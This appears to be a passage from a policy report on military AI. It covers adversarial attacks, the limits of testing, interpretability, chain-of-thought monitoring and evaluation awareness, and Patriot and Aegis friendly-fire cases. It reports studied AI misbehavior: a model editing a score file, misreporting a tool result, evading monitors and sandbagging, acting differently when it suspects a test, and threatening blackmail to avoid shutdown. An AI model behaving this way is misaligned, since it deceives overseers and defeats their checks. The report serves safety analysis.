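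Camouflage also works with genuine light, and it is far older than electricity. But camouflage is meant to fool people, while a truck altered to fool an AI system may still look like a truck to anyone who glances at it. Having a person check is therefore a good defense, provided the check is actually done.

In RAND's scenario, people review everything the software reports, so they would soon discover a false alarm, but they do not review the pictures in which it reported nothing. Suppose software examines 10,000 pictures a day, and analysts also check a random 1 percent of those it passed over. If the enemy hides a launcher from the software in 20 pictures a day, the analysts will find one after five days on average. By then they will have missed about 100, whereas a radar operator knows within seconds that the radar has been jammed.

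Altered inputs are a familiar kind of problem once someone notices them. Zhang and colleagues compare them with the electronic warfare of the Second World War, in which each side kept defeating the other's radar and the side that reacted faster gained the advantage. They expect a software update to take hours and retraining personnel to take weeks. The electrical precedent is reassuring about repair but much less so about discovery, because the time needed to discover an attack depends largely on luck and spot checks.

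Backdoors are closer to sabotage than to spoofing. In September 2024, thousands of pagers belonging to Hezbollah members exploded because Israeli agents had built explosives into them before Hezbollah bought them. The pagers had worked normally for months. A laboratory could in principle find explosives because they are physical, but a backdoor is spread across a model's parameters and is hard to find by inspection.

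Hidden instructions have no good electrical parallel. A spoofed receiver gives a crew a false position, but the crew still decides where to steer. An agent that follows an enemy's instruction may send a message or move supplies itself, without anyone on its own side making a decision that could be checked.

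## Opacity: learned behavior that is hard to read or fully test

A backdoor stays hidden because nobody can read a model's rules from its parameters. The rules of a model that no enemy has tampered with are just as hard to read. Its owner can inspect every parameter and still not know how the model will classify a truck lying on its side, so the owner has to test it.

### Deriving a motor, testing a model

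An engineer can work out what an electric motor will do before anyone builds it. In a simple direct-current motor, the turning force (torque) depends on the current, and the speed depends on the voltage and the current:

torque = k × I

speed = (V − I × R) / k

V is the voltage, I the current, R the resistance of the windings, and k a constant set by the magnets and the windings. Suppose V is 100 volts, R is 1 ohm and k is 0.5. With a load that needs 10 newton-meters of torque, the motor draws 20 amps and turns at 160 radians per second, or about 1,500 revolutions per minute. If the load doubles, the current rises to 40 amps, the speed falls to about 1,150 revolutions per minute, and the heat in the windings quadruples from 400 to 1,600 watts. The engineer can use these figures to choose the cooling and the fuse.

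A trained model has no such formulas. A computer can run it on one picture and get an answer, but nobody can calculate from the parameters how the model's accuracy will change when snow covers half of each truck.

Steam power complicates this contrast. Thomas Newcomen built a working steam engine in 1712, but Sadi Carnot didn't publish the first theory of how much work such engines could do until 1824, and physicists stated the laws of thermodynamics only around 1850. Before Carnot, engineers improved steam engines by trial for more than a century. So a technology can be useful and matter in war before anyone can explain it.

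Steam boilers kept exploding for decades after 1850, until makers and inspectors reduced the danger with stronger metal, better valves and pressure tests rather than thermodynamics. To test a boiler meant to run at 100 pounds per square inch, an inspector would fill it with water at, say, 150. A boiler that holds the higher pressure will almost certainly hold the lower one, but a trained model's success on a hard test does not guarantee success on an easier one. A model may find a truck in fog and then miss it in sunshine because someone has put a printed pattern on the hood.

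### Three reasons people call a system opaque

A secret system is opaque to outsiders, but someone else understands it. In Scharre's example of two countries with patrolling drones, neither country can read the other's software. Access through a contract, a treaty or a captured drone solves this problem.

Complexity makes a system hard to follow even when people understand each part. The 2003 blackout and the F-22s' failure at the International Date Line surprised the people who ran those systems, and complexity also causes normal accidents. But investigators can usually reconstruct what happened, because people designed the grid and wrote the software, so each part can be compared with what its designer intended.

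Training produces rules that no one wrote, so investigators can't check them against an author's intent, even if the developer gives them everything. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues studied models that looked for pneumonia in chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. The models often did worse on X-rays from hospitals they had not trained on. They could identify which hospital system an image came from almost perfectly, and since pneumonia was more common in some hospitals than others, this gave them a shortcut to the right answer that no one had intended them to learn.

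A system can be opaque because its details are secret, because it is complex, or because it learned its own rules. Only learned rules make it opaque to everyone, including its maker. Electrical equipment has always had secrets and complexity, but it did not learn its own rules. The closest military precedent is the Soviet dogs that learned to look for the smell of diesel. A general language model that an army licenses can be opaque in all three ways at once, and a contract that gives the army full access to the model would remove only the secrecy.

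### What a clean test record proves

If nobody can derive a model's behavior, testers have to estimate it by trial. Suppose a drone's software has an unknown chance *p* of attacking the wrong target on each flight. Its chance of making no error in *n* independent flights is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1 in 1,000, the chance of 3,000 clean flights is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. After 3,000 clean flights, a tester can therefore say the error rate is probably below 1 in 1,000, because a higher rate would produce such a record less than 5 percent of the time.

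By the same calculation, after *n* trials with no failures, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20.) A hundred clean trials show only that the rate is probably below 3 percent, and showing a rate below one in a million takes about three million clean trials. If one trial fails, the tester needs about 4,700 trials in total, rather than 3,000, to show a rate below 1 in 1,000.

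The bound is less reassuring in a large campaign. US Central Command claimed to have struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its operation against Iran, according to Homeland Security News Wire. If software with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 had picked them all, and nobody had corrected it, it would have picked about one wrong target that day.

Testers can also overcount their trials. A drone that films one truck for 100 seconds at 30 frames a second produces 3,000 pictures. They all show the same truck in the same light against the same background, so they are closer to one trial than to 3,000.

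### Why wartime conditions defeat the calculation

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the trials resemble the conditions in which the system will work. Suppose that 2,970 of the 3,000 error-free flights took place in clear weather and 30 in snow. For snow alone, the upper bound is 3/30, or 10 percent. If the true error rate in snow were 5 percent, the software would still have about a 21 percent chance of completing all 30 snowy flights without an error. An army that relied on the overall bound of 0.1 percent and then fought in snow would see errors at 50 times that rate.

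Engines, like learned models, can fail in conditions that nobody tested, but engineers know which conditions matter to an engine, such as heat, dust and load, and can test each to its limit. Nobody has a complete list of such conditions for a learned model. Zech and colleagues' models depended on which hospital took the image, and few testers would have thought to vary that.

The rule also gives no bound on errors that an enemy causes on purpose. Suppose the software ignores any truck with its tarpaulins arranged in a certain way, which happens by accident on one truck in 10,000. The flaw would probably not show up in 3,000 trials, but an enemy who found it could arrange the tarpaulins that way on every truck.

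The record also goes out of date when the software changes. Retraining a model to see through the tarpaulins produces a new model with no test record of its own. An army that updated its drones weekly to keep up with the enemy would need 3,000 new trials without a failure each week to keep claiming a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. Simulations can supply that many, but then the claim depends on how closely they resemble the war.

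Testing can still establish a lot about a model that reads serial numbers off crates in a warehouse, where conditions change slowly and nobody is trying to fool it.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to avoid these limits by finding out how a model reaches its answers. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published a method called the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

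A language model processes text in a series of layers, and its internal state after each layer is a long list of numbers. The researchers measured how a small change in those numbers would alter what the model wrote from that point on, then averaged the effect over 1,000 sample texts to get a table of numbers for each layer. Multiplying the model's internal state at a layer by that layer's table produces a ranked list of words that the state makes the model more likely to write later. The list can include words that never appear in the text.

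In one prompt, the researchers asked Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The word "spider" appeared in the lens partway through the processing, though Claude wrote only "8." When the researchers replaced the internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant," Claude answered "6." This shows that the pattern helped produce the answer.

The lens has already detected misbehavior. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to improve a system's performance score and instead edited the file that held the score. As it entered the false values, the word "manipulation" appeared in the lens's output.

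But a clean reading does not show that a model is safe. The patterns that the lens finds account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. The basic method finds only concepts that match a single item in the model's vocabulary, and its readings from about the first third of the layers are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues say it captures the underlying structure only approximately. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research on language models at Google DeepMind, has reproduced some of the findings on another model, so the method is not limited to Claude. However, it depends on words, so it does not carry over directly to a drone's target recognizer, which produces no text.

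Interpretability is currently better at explaining a known failure than at ruling out unknown ones. Anthropic's February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 describes a test in which a software tool gave the wrong answer to a math problem, 492 instead of 491, and the model told the user that the tool had returned 491. Researchers traced the cause only after testers had noticed the error. They found that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool, and that this earlier result had outweighed the tool's. An army would want to know about this behavior before it let an agent report what a radar had detected.

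### Reading the model's own reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer. This text is much easier to read than the model's parameters. If an agent writes that it will disable a log so that nobody notices, a person or another program reading the text can stop it.

Monitoring a model's written reasoning works only if that reasoning reflects what the model is doing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on September 3, reported that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers instructed it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes got past the monitors while carrying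 out sabotage. According to Gizmodo, the fuller technical report calls the drop in monitorability "substantial."

OpenAI stresses that most of these results come from tests in which it told the model to hide. It found no sign that Astra conceals coded messages in ordinary-looking text. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from its staff, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. That is encouraging, but if the flags came partly from reading the chain of thought, a model that reveals less there would also receive fewer flags. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models that do not depend on the chain of thought.

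The trend may continue for technical reasons. Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly so that a model can do more work before it writes anything. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than that other companies might extend the technique until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning.

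A military buyer can require readable reasoning in a contract, but it may have to accept a less capable model in return, and rivals may not make the same choice.

### Models that recognize a test

Testing also assumes that a system behaves the same way under test as in use. Volkswagen sold diesel cars that violated this assumption. Their software detected emissions tests and turned on the full pollution controls only then. Engineers had deliberately written that software, and investigators eventually found it. Language models can recognize tests even though nobody wrote a rule telling them to.

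Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, worked with OpenAI in 2025 to train two models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from the user. After the training, the rate of covert actions in test cases fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent for one of the models, o3. The trained models' reasoning also included more remarks that they might be in a test. When the researchers added or removed such remarks, the rate of covert actions changed, so part of the improvement may have come from the models recognizing the test.

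Later models are better at recognizing tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use and asked which were which. A model's score is roughly the chance that it rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model scored highest.

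Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so their scores do not show how often a model considers unprompted whether it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Opus 4.6 both with and without such a prompt. According to Anthropic, the model picked out the test from a pair of conversations 80 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned that it might be in a test in 2.3 percent of the institute's interactions, compared with 11 percent for Opus 4.5. A tester who counted only these remarks would have thought that awareness of testing was declining.

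Apollo found the opposite in an early version of the same model, which often wrote that it was being tested. Apollo gave no formal assessment because it did not believe it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. The two groups used different tests, which may explain why their results differed. Anthropic reported in June that its later model Mythos 5 also shows significant awareness of being tested, which it does not always put into words.

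The clearest evidence that suspecting a test changes a model's behavior comes from the Jacobian lens. In a staged scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant and discovered that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down. Earlier Claude models sometimes threatened to expose him, but the unmodified Sonnet 4.5 never did. The words "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens before the model had written anything. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the patterns associated with such words, the model threatened blackmail in some runs.

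Other experiments point to a smaller effect. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one in which adding or deleting written remarks about being tested barely changed the answers of several open models. Both results can be right, because those experiments altered only what the models wrote, while the blackmail experiment altered internal processing. The size of the effect also seems to vary between models.

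A military model might make the reverse error too and mistake a real crisis for a war game, since the two contain similar messages. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave badly in a simulation because it has worked out that its actions there have no consequences. Opus 4.6 sometimes raised the possibility that it was being tested when something was broken, such as an empty database, and a cyberattack might well leave a headquarters with empty databases. Nobody has reported a military agent making this mistake, and a drone's image recognizer cannot make it because it has no concept of a test.

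### Is a captain any easier to read?

People who are less worried about opacity argue that human subordinates are opaque too. A colonel cannot inspect her captain's brain, and his explanation of a decision may be a rationalization. She trusts him because of his record. On the Texas National Security Review podcast, the host Sheena Greitens warned against comparing a fallible AI with an infallible human, and Horowitz agreed.

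The reply is right that people can trust something they cannot explain, but it does not show that a record means as much for a model as for a captain. No captain goes through 3,000 trials. By the 3/*n* rule, a perfect score on 50 exercises shows only that his error rate is probably below 6 percent. The colonel can still rely on his record because she knows what people are like. Similarly, an examiner can license a driver after less than an hour on the road without checking whether the driver would recognize a child in a dinosaur costume as a child, because anyone who can drive through a town can do that.

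A good record on familiar inputs is a less reliable guide to how a model will handle new ones than it is for a person. In 2019 Michael Alcorn and colleagues showed that image-recognition software could identify a computer-generated school bus from the usual angle but call it a punching bag from another. An early version of Opus 4.6 replied in Russian to someone who had written in English about drinking vodka at three in the morning, apparently because it had inferred that the writer was Russian.

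Some of the models' errors resemble human ones. When Opus 4.6 wrongly told the user that the tool had returned the answer it expected, it did something close to what the crew of the *Vincennes* did when they reported a climbing airliner as descending. Language models learn from human writing, which may give them some human failings that an officer would anticipate.

Armies have had centuries to learn how people fail. They know that sentries fall asleep and that frightened soldiers shoot early, so they rotate guards and drill soldiers. They are still learning how models fail. A commander might reasonably prefer a lookout who misses 2 percent of trucks, mostly at the end of a long watch, to software that misses 1 percent under conditions nobody has identified, because she can plan around the lookout's errors.

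Models are easier to study than people in other ways. Testers can run one model thousands of times in a day from exactly the same starting point, and the results apply to every copy of that version. They can also alter its internal state and observe the effect, as Anthropic did in the blackmail scenario, which a commander cannot do with an officer. But an officer remains the same person after moving to a new post, while a supplier may replace a model with a new version every few months.

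### How the Pentagon says it handles the problem

American policy on autonomous weapons, set out in Directive 3000.09, relies on testing, limits and training, and does not require anyone to be able to explain a weapon's software fully. The directive calls for realistic tests of whether a weapon works as expected against enemies who adapt and use countermeasures. If the system later changes, including through machine learning, it must be tested again. Commanders and operators must be trained in what the weapon's autonomy can and cannot do.

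The ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon adopted in 2020 also call for each system to have explicit, well-defined uses, and for testers to check its safety within those uses throughout its life. This is a sensible response to the 3/*n* problem, because an army that will fly a drone only in clear weather against vehicles in open country can run 3,000 trials in those conditions and leave snow for later. But an enemy who learns of the limit can wait for snow, and a commander who is losing may fly the drone in snow anyway.

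The approach suits a general-purpose agent as badly as Article 36 does, because the agent has no fixed use. The directive's requirement to test against adaptive enemies is also hard to meet, because testers playing the enemy cannot match a real one that has months to experiment.

The Pentagon also has fewer people to supervise such tests. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered cuts to the office that oversees operational testing of major weapons, reducing its staff from 94 to 46. He called the office redundant, and the military services still do their own testing. The AI Acceleration Strategy later added to the pressure for speed.

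Wartime use could in principle supply the representative trials that peacetime testing cannot, since every strike happens under real conditions. That works only if someone finds out how each strike turned out, and Sullivan's point about undetected mistakes applies here. Three thousand strikes with no known error are weak evidence of reliability if nobody checked most of them.

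## Can careful organizations keep AI accidents rare?

If an army cannot read or fully test its software, it has to rely on operators to notice when the software goes wrong. Horowitz expects militaries to learn to do this, as they have with earlier technologies. Scharre and Maas use Perrow's theory that some systems will have accidents no matter how well people run them. Air defense is the closest military test of who is right, because its crews have supervised highly automated weapons for about 40 years.

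### Organizations that rarely fail

In the mid-1980s a group at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organizations that did dangerous work but seldom had serious accidents, as Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*. The group worked with American air traffic controllers, the crews of nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, and the California electricity company Pacific Gas and Electric. In 1991 two of its members, Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini, wrote that these organizations ran complex, tightly coupled technology far more reliably than existing theory predicted, according to Psych Safety's *Working in Practice But Not in Theory*, a summary of their paper.

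The explanation became known as high-reliability theory. Leaders of these organizations put safety ahead of output, keep backups for people as well as machines, train constantly, and treat small errors as warnings. The organizations also have a practical answer to Perrow's contradiction over who should be in charge. A carrier crew follows rank and written procedure on a quiet day, but when aircraft are landing every minute, decisions pass to whoever knows most about the problem. Even a junior sailor who sees a hazard on the deck can stop a landing.

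Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, tested this theory against Perrow's in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of American nuclear forces. These forces had every reason to be careful, and no nuclear war had started by accident, but Sagan found a long list of close calls. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into the signal for nuclear-armed interceptors to take off. An officer stopped them by driving toward the runway and flashing his headlights.

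Safeguards caused some of the danger. In 1968 a B-52 with four hydrogen bombs crashed near the American base at Thule, Greenland. Its crew had been circling there to report whether the base's warning radar was still standing. If the plane had hit the base, commanders might have lost contact with the radar and the plane at once, as they would have expected in a Soviet attack. Sagan also found that officers had reasons to play down errors. He concluded that Perrow's theory explained the record better, although the officer with the headlights acted as high-reliability researchers would have hoped.

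Applied to AI, high-reliability theory predicts that units using the same software will have very different accident rates, with lower rates where crews train hard and admit mistakes. Sagan's argument allows for some improvement but predicts that serious accidents will still happen in the best units, sometimes because of the safeguards, and that official records will understate them.

A single accident rarely settles the dispute, because a defender of high-reliability theory can say that the organization had stopped being careful. The Berkeley group studied how Pacific Gas and Electric operated its grid. The company later pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter because a worn part on one of its power lines had started a wildfire in 2018. The fire does not refute the group's findings, since they did not cover how the company maintained old towers, but it does show that a good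 safety record in one part of an organization is little evidence of safety in the rest.

### How Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft

The Patriot is an American Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only when an operator authorizes the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on the system since the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), he writes that a contractor's engineer told him the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down Soviet nuclear warheads at the edge of space, where almost anything on the radar would be hostile. Patriot crews watch lower skies that are full of their own side's aircraft.

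The Army at first told Patriot crews not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews needed it because Iraqi Scud missiles arrived too fast for people to manage each shot. The Army came home confident, though scientists later disputed how many Scuds the Patriots had hit. In 1992, Hawley wrote a paper warning against relying on automatic mode but could not persuade anyone to act on it.

On the night of March 22, 2003, two days into the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), when the plane began its descent, a Patriot battery's software classified it as an incoming anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. Programmers had made the criteria broad enough to cover many such missiles from around the world, and the descending Tornado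 met them.

The crew then checked the aircraft's identity using identification friend or foe (IFF), a system in which a radar sends a coded signal and a friendly aircraft's transponder replies automatically. The Tornado did not reply to the encrypted signal, probably because its transponder had lost power without triggering a cockpit warning. The battery could not use a simpler, unencrypted code because nobody had loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still coming from the United States, so the crew was reaching headquarters through another battery's radio and knew little about what else was in the air.

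The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, and both airmen died. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the plane as its path changed, but the Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command found no negligence because the crew had followed the rules.

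Two days later, an American F-16 pilot fired a missile at a Patriot battery after being warned that a radar had targeted him. A television reporter with that unit, whose account appears in the AI Incident Database, said the crews had sometimes been seeing incoming missiles that did not exist.

After the Tornado, commanders added a safeguard. Batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so that someone could take a second look before anything fired. On April 2, interference between radars produced a false missile track. The officer directing the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare. But because the batteries were still in automatic mode, readying a launcher allowed it to fire, and the first one available did. Hawley explains that the interceptor's own seeker searched for a ballistic missile, but found a US Navy F/A-18 instead.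 The interceptor killed the pilot, Nathan White.

Several people had looked at the false track, but these backups made the system look more reliable than it was. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported that operators at two batteries and a command center all took the jet for an Iraqi missile. If three checkers each miss one false track in ten, and their errors are independent, all three will miss one in a thousand. If they are looking at the same false picture, all three may miss close to one in ten.

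### What the investigators blamed

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, judged the Patriot's missile defense a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none did any damage. The board attributed the friendly-fire incidents to poor IFF equipment, weak links between air-defense systems, and a largely automatic way of operating. Automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but not this war, in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. The board recommended giving operators more control, with new software, displays and training to support this.

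It also said the IFF problem was no surprise, since it had shown up in many exercises, and called the failure to fix it puzzling. High-reliability organizations are supposed to act on that kind of warning.

Hawley blamed training most. After 1991 the Army cut crews' experience and training because it assumed automation required less skill. Training rewarded rote drills, so operators, like the software, did badly in unfamiliar situations. He thinks people are poor at watching a machine that is nearly always right, and that an automated weapon with an undertrained crew is in effect fully automatic.

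Afterward, the Army added checks before firing, and instructors taught crews to question the system's classifications. But training did not become much longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became experts. When operational tests went off script, crews kept making the same kinds of mistake.

This history gives some support to both theories. Hawley calls such shootdowns normal accidents in Perrow's sense, though he also faults Patriot units for not being high-reliability organizations, and lists nuclear submarines and carrier decks as examples of what they could become. He had described the errors 11 years earlier, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that interactions in such systems always surprise people. But he adds that his field predicts the kinds of error much better than their number or timing.

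### What the crew of the *Vincennes* did with correct data

When the *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, its Aegis system was tracking the plane accurately. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) shows how the crew came to a different conclusion about the plane in just over seven minutes.

The airliner took off 27 minutes late from an airport that Iranian fighters also used. A sailor queried its transponder but left his cursor over the airport instead of moving it with the plane. He received a military code once, possibly from an aircraft on the ground. The crew associated that code with Iranian F-14 fighters, and he announced an F-14. One officer suggested it might be a commercial flight, but nobody pursued the idea.

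The petty officer tracking the plane then began reporting that it was descending toward the ship, although his own screen showed it climbing. Navy medical officers suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which a stressed person who is sure what is happening misreads whatever doesn't fit. The officer in charge of air defense had the correct altitude on his console but did not look. He passed the report to the captain, who was busy with the gunboats and whose large displays could not show altitude. The captain had declined to fire at 20 miles, but gave the order when the plane was about ten miles away, with less than a minute to decide.

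Senior officers disagreed about how much the false report mattered. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, thought it might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it was decisive, because the aircraft was ignoring warnings and approaching a ship already in a fight. But another American ship nearby, the *Sides*, judged the same plane harmless seconds before the *Vincennes* fired, according to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*.

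The *Vincennes* case is evidence against the view that more human control makes a weapon safe. The DSB's remedy for the Patriot was more human involvement, but people were involved at every step on the *Vincennes*. A simple program that compared what the petty officer said with what the radar measured would have caught the error, and speech recognition now makes such a program easy to build. Horowitz could fairly cite this as a use of AI that would lower the risk.

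### Aegis practice since then, and the *Gettysburg*

In *Army of None*, Scharre compares the Army's use of Patriot in 2003 with the Navy's later use of Aegis, which he watched crews practice at a training center in Dahlgren, Virginia. Patriot's automatic mode was close to all or nothing. An Aegis captain chooses among the ship's doctrine statements, sailors spend a long time learning what each one will do, and a key can physically prevent the weapons from firing. Scharre thinks the Patriot crews had handed judgment to the machine, while the Aegis crews used it to carry out decisions they had already made.

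He also cites SUBSAFE, the safety program the Navy created after the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963. From 1915 to 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat. Since then it has lost one, the *Scorpion* in 1968, which had not completed the program's certification. Under SUBSAFE, the managers responsible for a submarine's cost and schedule cannot overrule the engineers responsible for its safety.

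This is good evidence that a military can make a dangerous machine much safer, but the safety of a submarine hull does not depend on telling friends from enemies. The comparison between Patriot and Aegis is also uneven, because Aegis crews fought few real air battles between 1988 and 2018, when Scharre's book was published.

The fighting in the Red Sea was a harder test. On December 22, 2024, local time, the cruiser *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at two F/A-18s returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman*. One hit its target after the two crew members ejected, and the other passed just behind the second jet. The ship had the latest version of Aegis, according to the American Homefront Project (2025).

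Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) summarizes the Navy's 152-page investigation. Link 16, the network ships and aircraft use to share what they detect, had been failing for weeks and was down for about three hours that evening. The IFF system also had known faults that the strike group had left mostly unrepaired. The *Gettysburg* had spent nearly 60 percent of its time at sea apart from the carrier, and had been in the Red Sea for only a few days. Its crew believed all friendly aircraft had landed, so they labeled the two jets "unknown." After a pilot radioed "Stop shooting at us," the staff officer on watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

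Broken identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, poor communications and crews who trusted false information had also contributed to the Patriot shootdowns 21 years earlier. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames the 2024 shootdown on too little joint training and a crew that did not challenge its captain's mistake forcefully enough.

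The same release describes trouble on the *Truman* itself, a ship of the type the Berkeley group had admired. It collided with a merchant ship, lost a jet overboard while dodging a missile, and lost another when a poorly maintained arresting wire failed. Nobody died in any of these incidents, and landings resumed within hours of the wire failure, which a high-reliability theorist could call resilience. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) notes that officials repeatedly called all four incidents preventable. This is consistent with Perrow's claim that people could have prevented almost any particular accident, but that some accident would happen anyway.

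### From written rules to learned ones

A person who supervises a learned AI system will also get bored, trust it after a run of successes, and struggle to take over in the last minute. Training may be the hardest part. Hawley wants crews to practice on difficult cases until they know when to doubt the system, but an instructor can prepare such cases only if he knows where the system tends to fail.

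After the Tornado was shot down, British investigators could read the rule for classifying missiles and see that it should have covered only those Iraq was known to have. A learned classifier has no such rule to correct, so an army could only retrain it or forbid crews to use it near friendly air routes. A ban would be cruder than retraining but easier to verify.

The *Vincennes* crew had the aircraft's accurate altitude on a screen that anyone could check. A system that combines several sensors and displays only "hostile, 90 percent" might leave them with no independent reading to check. Designers can avoid this by keeping the raw altitude on the display. But armies buy these systems largely for speed, and faster recommendations leave less time to look at raw data.

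### Experience, stability and open reporting

High-reliability practice needs long experience with a system. The Patriot had been in service for 19 years by 2003, but that was not enough, because crews rotated quickly and the Army had learned the wrong lesson from one short war. Military users of commercial AI will have less experience with each model, since the Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy, issued in January 2026, aims to field the newest models within 30 days of their public release. An analyst may return from each summer's leave to a different model, whereas a sailor can work with the same radar for a whole career. Some knowledge will carry over between versions, such as the habit of checking a model's sources, but knowledge of exactly where the old version failed may not.

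It also needs fairly stable conditions. Air traffic controllers can keep planes on the ground when the sky is too crowded, and a carrier in peacetime can stop landings, but in a war the enemy sets the pace. On the night of the *Gettysburg* accident, the Houthis responded to American strikes faster than planners had expected, and commanders hurriedly reassigned jets to air defense. The theory is more encouraging for an office that uses AI to forecast demand for spare parts, because its conditions are close to those of peacetime.

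People also have to be able to report errors without ruining their careers. In *New Tech, Old Traps*, a 2026 Texas National Security Review podcast, the Stanford scholar Herb Lin says that the American political system punishes failure instead of learning from it, and that bosses do not praise people for revealing problems. The evidence on the Navy is mixed. It investigated the *Gettysburg* shootdown in detail and sent the findings to dozens of units, and the fleet commander admitted that he had misjudged the risk. Yet after the aircrew shared their accounts with squadron mates, a third party posted them on social media, and investigators found that the aircrew were upset because nobody seemed to be acting to prevent a repeat.

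In a speech to senior officers at Quantico in September 2025, Defense Secretary Hegseth promised to change how long minor infractions stay on a service member's record, so that honest mistakes would not end careers. That could encourage people to report mistakes. But he also promised an end to anonymous complaints to inspectors general, which could discourage a junior sailor from reporting a superior who ignores faulty software.

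The offices that should catch what units miss have mostly been weakened. In 2025 Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's operational testing office by about half. That office was the one with the independence to tell Congress that a weapon did not work. In March 2025 news organizations reported that the Pentagon planned to close the office responsible for policy on reducing civilian harm, along with a center that helped commanders apply that policy. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which publishes guidance on testing AI and also promotes its use, has reported since August 2025 to Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, who wants faster adoption. Under SUBSAFE, by contrast, the people pressing for delivery do not control the people checking safety.

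Congress has pushed somewhat the other way. One law requires the Pentagon to report regularly on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. The fiscal year 2026 defense act requires it to form a team to assess AI models across the department, with a common framework due in 2027. Under the 30-day goal, forces would have fielded several generations of models by then. Britain may have similar problems. *Britain's military AI revolution* (Overton, 2026) warns of secrecy, reliance on contractors and weak safeguards as British forces adopt AI quickly.

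American forces are adopting AI without several of the conditions that high-reliability theory requires, so even someone who accepts the theory should not yet expect them to keep AI accidents rare. This evidence does not show that AI accidents are already common.

### Which records would settle the matter

Air forces publish serious accidents per 100,000 flight hours, which lets them compare aircraft and years. A similar rate for AI would need a count of errors and a count of uses, and it would depend heavily on what counts as a use. Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft in about 41,000 sorties, or one in 20,500, which is the rate that matters to a pilot deciding whether to fly. Hawley counts 11 Patriot engagements in the whole war, so 18 percent of them hit a friendly aircraft, which matters to a crew deciding whether to believe an alarm.

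Serious accidents are too rare to show quickly whether AI helps. Suppose human-only units have one serious accident per 10,000 hours, and AI cuts that rate in half. To have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing the improvement from luck, an analyst would need about 70 accidents across both groups, or around 450,000 hours of operation in each. If near misses are 50 times as common and AI also halves their rate, 9,000 hours in each group would be enough.

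American civil aviation collects reports of near misses through a confidential system run by NASA. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation normally avoid a penalty. A military version for AI could also use the software's own logs, which can record every recommendation, the operator's response and how long it took. The logs matter because a rise in voluntary reports may mean more danger or more honesty, and a unit that reports no errors may be the least safe. The logs would still miss errors that nobody discovers, so someone would have to check a random sample of strikes and rejected targets on the ground or in later imagery.

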